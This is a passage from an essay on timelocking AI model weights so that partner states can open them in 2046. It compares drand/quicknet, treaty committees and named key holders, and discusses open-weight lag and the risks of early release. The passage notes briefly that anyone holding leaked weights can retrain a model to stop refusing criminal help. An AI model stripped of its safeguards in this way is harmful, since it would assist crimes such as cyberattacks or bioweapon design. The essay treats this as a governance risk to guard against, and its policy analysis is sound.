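The weights may also not be the whole product. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on testing AI in public, notes that the running weights of a social network's recommendation engine would not be enough to establish which system had been released. An online AI service similarly adds instructions, filters and other software to its model, and the partner states should ask for these in the locked package too. They should also save a few thousand questions and answers from the online service to compare with the opened model's answers in 2046.

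By then a failed comparison could at most support a claim for damages, if the supplier still existed.

### What 2026 weights will be worth in 2046

Partner states will probably have better models than the locked ones by 2046, and they may be able to get them for free. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are only months behind the best closed models.

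*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag differently, as the number of days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open one matching it. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

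The gap is larger in some fields, such as computer security (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of which are open, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter export controls on chips and new defences against copying other companies' models.

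Even a nine-month lag is short compared with a twenty-year lock. If someone had locked the original GPT-4's weights for three years in March 2023, the lock would have opened in March 2026. By then anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. That 22-point gap is almost three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Benchmark scores may overstate some models' ability, but probably not by that much.

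So if open models keep up, any lock longer than about a year gives the partner a model worse than the free ones. The best argument for a timelock is that companies may stop publishing good open models. According to @IT, RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights was growing. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1 and has since moved from open models to a closed one, Muse Spark. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. A state that expects to lose access to new open models has reason to want a locked copy of a good model, though it would want one that opens in two or three years.

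Old weights can also be useful for reasons other than their capability. A hospital may have built and tested its procedures around one model, and researchers may want to know how the AI of 2026 behaved. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that some users find particular models especially useful even when newer ones are more capable, and that retiring models restricts research on them.

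Someone also has to be able to run the weights. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested restarting old models from time to time, but added that this would cost more if the software they needed was hard to reinstall. Reinstalling it will probably be hard after twenty years, because it relies on other programs and on drivers for particular chips.

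A full written description of the model would therefore be more useful than a copy of its software. Running a language model mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which the computers of 2046 will be able to do. Programmers could use the description to write new software for those computers, but without it they might not know in what order to use the model's 2.4 trillion numbers.

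Few disks last twenty years, so the partner states will have to copy the encrypted file to new ones several times. The age program encrypts a file in chunks of 64 kilobytes and will not decrypt a chunk that has changed, so one damaged spot can stop decryption. Keeping several copies in different places and checking their hashes every year would protect against this at little cost.

### Early opening of a dangerous model

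If the file can't be opened on the planned date, another copy of the weights or of the file key can fix the problem, but nothing can undo an early opening. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing to help with crimes.

A backup makes non-release less likely but gives thieves another target. The supplier could split a copy of the file key among three national archives, so that any two could recover it, and ask them to release it if quicknet had failed by 2046. But two dishonest archives could together open the file as early as 2027. The backup would be a sensible precaution for a harmless model, but the supplier of a dangerous one might prefer to risk non-release.

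The danger of an early opening should shrink over time for the same reason as the value. An opening in 2027 could give criminals a better hacking tool than any they could download, at least until open models caught up, but one in 2042 would probably add little to what was already public.

However, some abilities may remain dangerous. Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack safeguards against misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biotechnology. Others reply that the practical barriers to making biological or nuclear weapons are far higher than the barriers to attacking software. If these barriers fell, a 2026 model that could help someone design a disease would still be a threat in 2046. People can fix a software flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to everybody takes much longer.

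A supplier might also discover in 2035 that its model has a dangerous ability nobody noticed in 2026, and with quicknet it couldn't cancel the release. It should therefore use an irrevocable lock only for a model that it would be willing to publish today, or that it is confident will be harmless by the release date. A model it would publish today hardly needs a lock for safety, though the supplier may still want one for commercial reasons.

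A twenty-year lock also gives attackers time to collect old shares. The drand team expects tlock to resist quantum computers for only about five years.

### Who can use the weights after the date

To let only the states read the weights after the release date, the supplier could add an inner layer of encryption and encrypt that layer's key separately with each state's public key. Each state could then read the weights without help from the others, but the theft of any one state's private key would expose the weights to everyone with a copy of the file.

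Once a state has removed both layers, encryption no longer restricts what it does with the weights. It can sell them or pass them to an ally, and an underpaid clerk can copy them onto a few disks.

The law may not help the supplier much. Legal opinion is divided on whether copyright covers weights, according to @IT, and companies that accuse others of copying their models' abilities tend to rely on their terms of service. The agreement could likewise bind the six states, but not a company in a seventh country that obtained the weights from one of them. The supplier should therefore assume that weights released to six governments will probably reach the rest of the world.

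### Proposals for sharing weights, and promises to keep them

None of the published proposals for sharing control of AI models relies on a public timelock. Most of them give the decision to people.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, comes closest to the 2046 agreement. It describes a project in which nine founding countries, led by the United States, develop advanced AI together. If technically feasible, they would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so four countries could block decryption. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project.

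Under the note's voting rules, releasing weights also requires two thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, enough for a veto. But if any six parts were enough for decryption, the other founders could open the weights without the United States. A treaty would have to make the voting rules and the cryptography match, to keep its members from discovering the difference during a crisis.

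*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and a national or international regulator decides whether to issue the decryption key. The scheme is meant to slow the deployment of risky models, so it sets no date by which the weights must be released.

Two other proposals would do more for a state facing a cut-off. One is to give the weights at the start to licensed companies or public agencies in each partner country, so that they can run the model locally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents this as an option for a US-led partnership, provided the licensees' computers are secure enough. A state with a local copy could keep its hospitals running in 2030, but the supplier would have to trust six governments with usable weights from the first day. The other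 is for states to build models together. Uppsala University (2026) suggests a multinational partnership that would guarantee members access to its models and a say in their development, but acknowledges that computing power and energy have been hard to pool.

Researchers have also looked for ways to let several parties use a model that none of them fully possesses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting a model so that each party holds different parameters, as well as methods based on joint encrypted computation and on secure chips. It reports relatively little earlier work on splitting and calls the secure-chip approach hypothetical. With a split model, any party whose parameters were needed could still cut off access by refusing to take part.

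The proposal whose delay most resembles a timelock would make releases compulsory. *Position* (2025) argues that leading AI companies should have to release small "analog" versions of their best models after a set delay, so that outsiders can study the models' safety. A law would enforce the delay, so a government could extend or abolish it.

Patell and Guest's proposal also involves escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until certain conditions are met, but for money or computer chips, not weights. They warn that a deposit large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and that one that looks large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. A country with such AI might also take its deposit back by force.

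On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It did not name an outside custodian or set a release date. The commitment would help a partner state in 2046 if quicknet had failed and Anthropic was still willing to cooperate, but it would end if Anthropic went bankrupt, which is the case a partner fears.

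Keeping weights is also much cheaper than keeping a model in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model, the first to go through the full process, on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to others on request. Anthropic did not promise the same for later models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

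### Who should hold the key

The six states and the supplier don't have to use the League. drand is open-source software, so they could run their own network under a treaty.

Such a committee could have 15 nodes, with six run by the partner states, four by organisations that the supplier and its government choose, and five by neutral institutions. With a threshold of nine, the partner states would need three neutral members to open the file early. The supplier's side would also need three neutral members to prevent the release, because that takes seven missing nodes, so the neutral institutions would decide any dispute.

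The treaty could include a charter with obligations that the League's operators don't have. The charter could require members to give a year's notice before leaving, host their nodes on their own territory and let inspectors watch them delete old shares. Inspectors still couldn't rule out a hidden copy, but a member that kept one would be breaking the treaty. The charter could also set a budget and specify who takes over the key if the committee dissolves.

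A treaty committee could even help in 2030 by running a service that Gailly and colleagues sketched, which signs a sentence once it comes true. The supplier could lock a second copy of the file key to the sentence "The supplier has ended its service to a partner state". If the committee agreed that this had happened, its signature would open the file that day. But the partner states would be judging a claim they stood to gain from, whereas most League operators have no stake in the file.

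A simpler option is to split the file key among named holders, such as national archives, courts or law firms, without running a network. They could release the key after a cut-off date or destroy it if the model turned out to be dangerous. A theft from them would expose only this file, while a theft of quicknet's master key would expose every file encrypted to that network. But a judge could order the holders to release or withhold the key. They would also need to refresh their shares, as drand's nodes do. *TeeDAO* (2026) also describes this protection.

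The supplier could also combine named holders with quicknet. The holders could open the file if an arbitrator confirmed a cut-off, and quicknet would open it in 2046 in any case.

| Who controls the key | Early opening | Non-release | Cancellation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The League's public network | a threshold of operators colludes | the League closes or loses too many shares | only by stopping the network | no known contract with users |
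| A treaty committee running drand | nine of 15 members agree, some of whom want the weights | seven of 15 members leave or refuse | seven members can refuse to sign | a charter, with inspections and penalties |
| Named key holders | enough holders cheat or obey a court order | too many holders lose or withhold their shares | holders can destroy their shares | contracts and courts |
| Named holders, with quicknet as a fallback | either group fails | both groups fail | holders can't stop the release in 2046 | contracts for the holders only |

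For partner states that mainly fear a cut-off, the combination is probably the best of the four. The named holders can act in 2030, but they can't keep the weights locked forever by refusing, because quicknet works without their consent. The supplier has to accept that the file could open early in two ways and that the release can't be cancelled.

A supplier with a dangerous model could require both the holders' shares and quicknet's signature. The file would then open early only if both the holders and quicknet's operators failed, and the holders could still cancel the release. But the partner states would get no help in 2030, and in 2046 they would again need somebody's permission.
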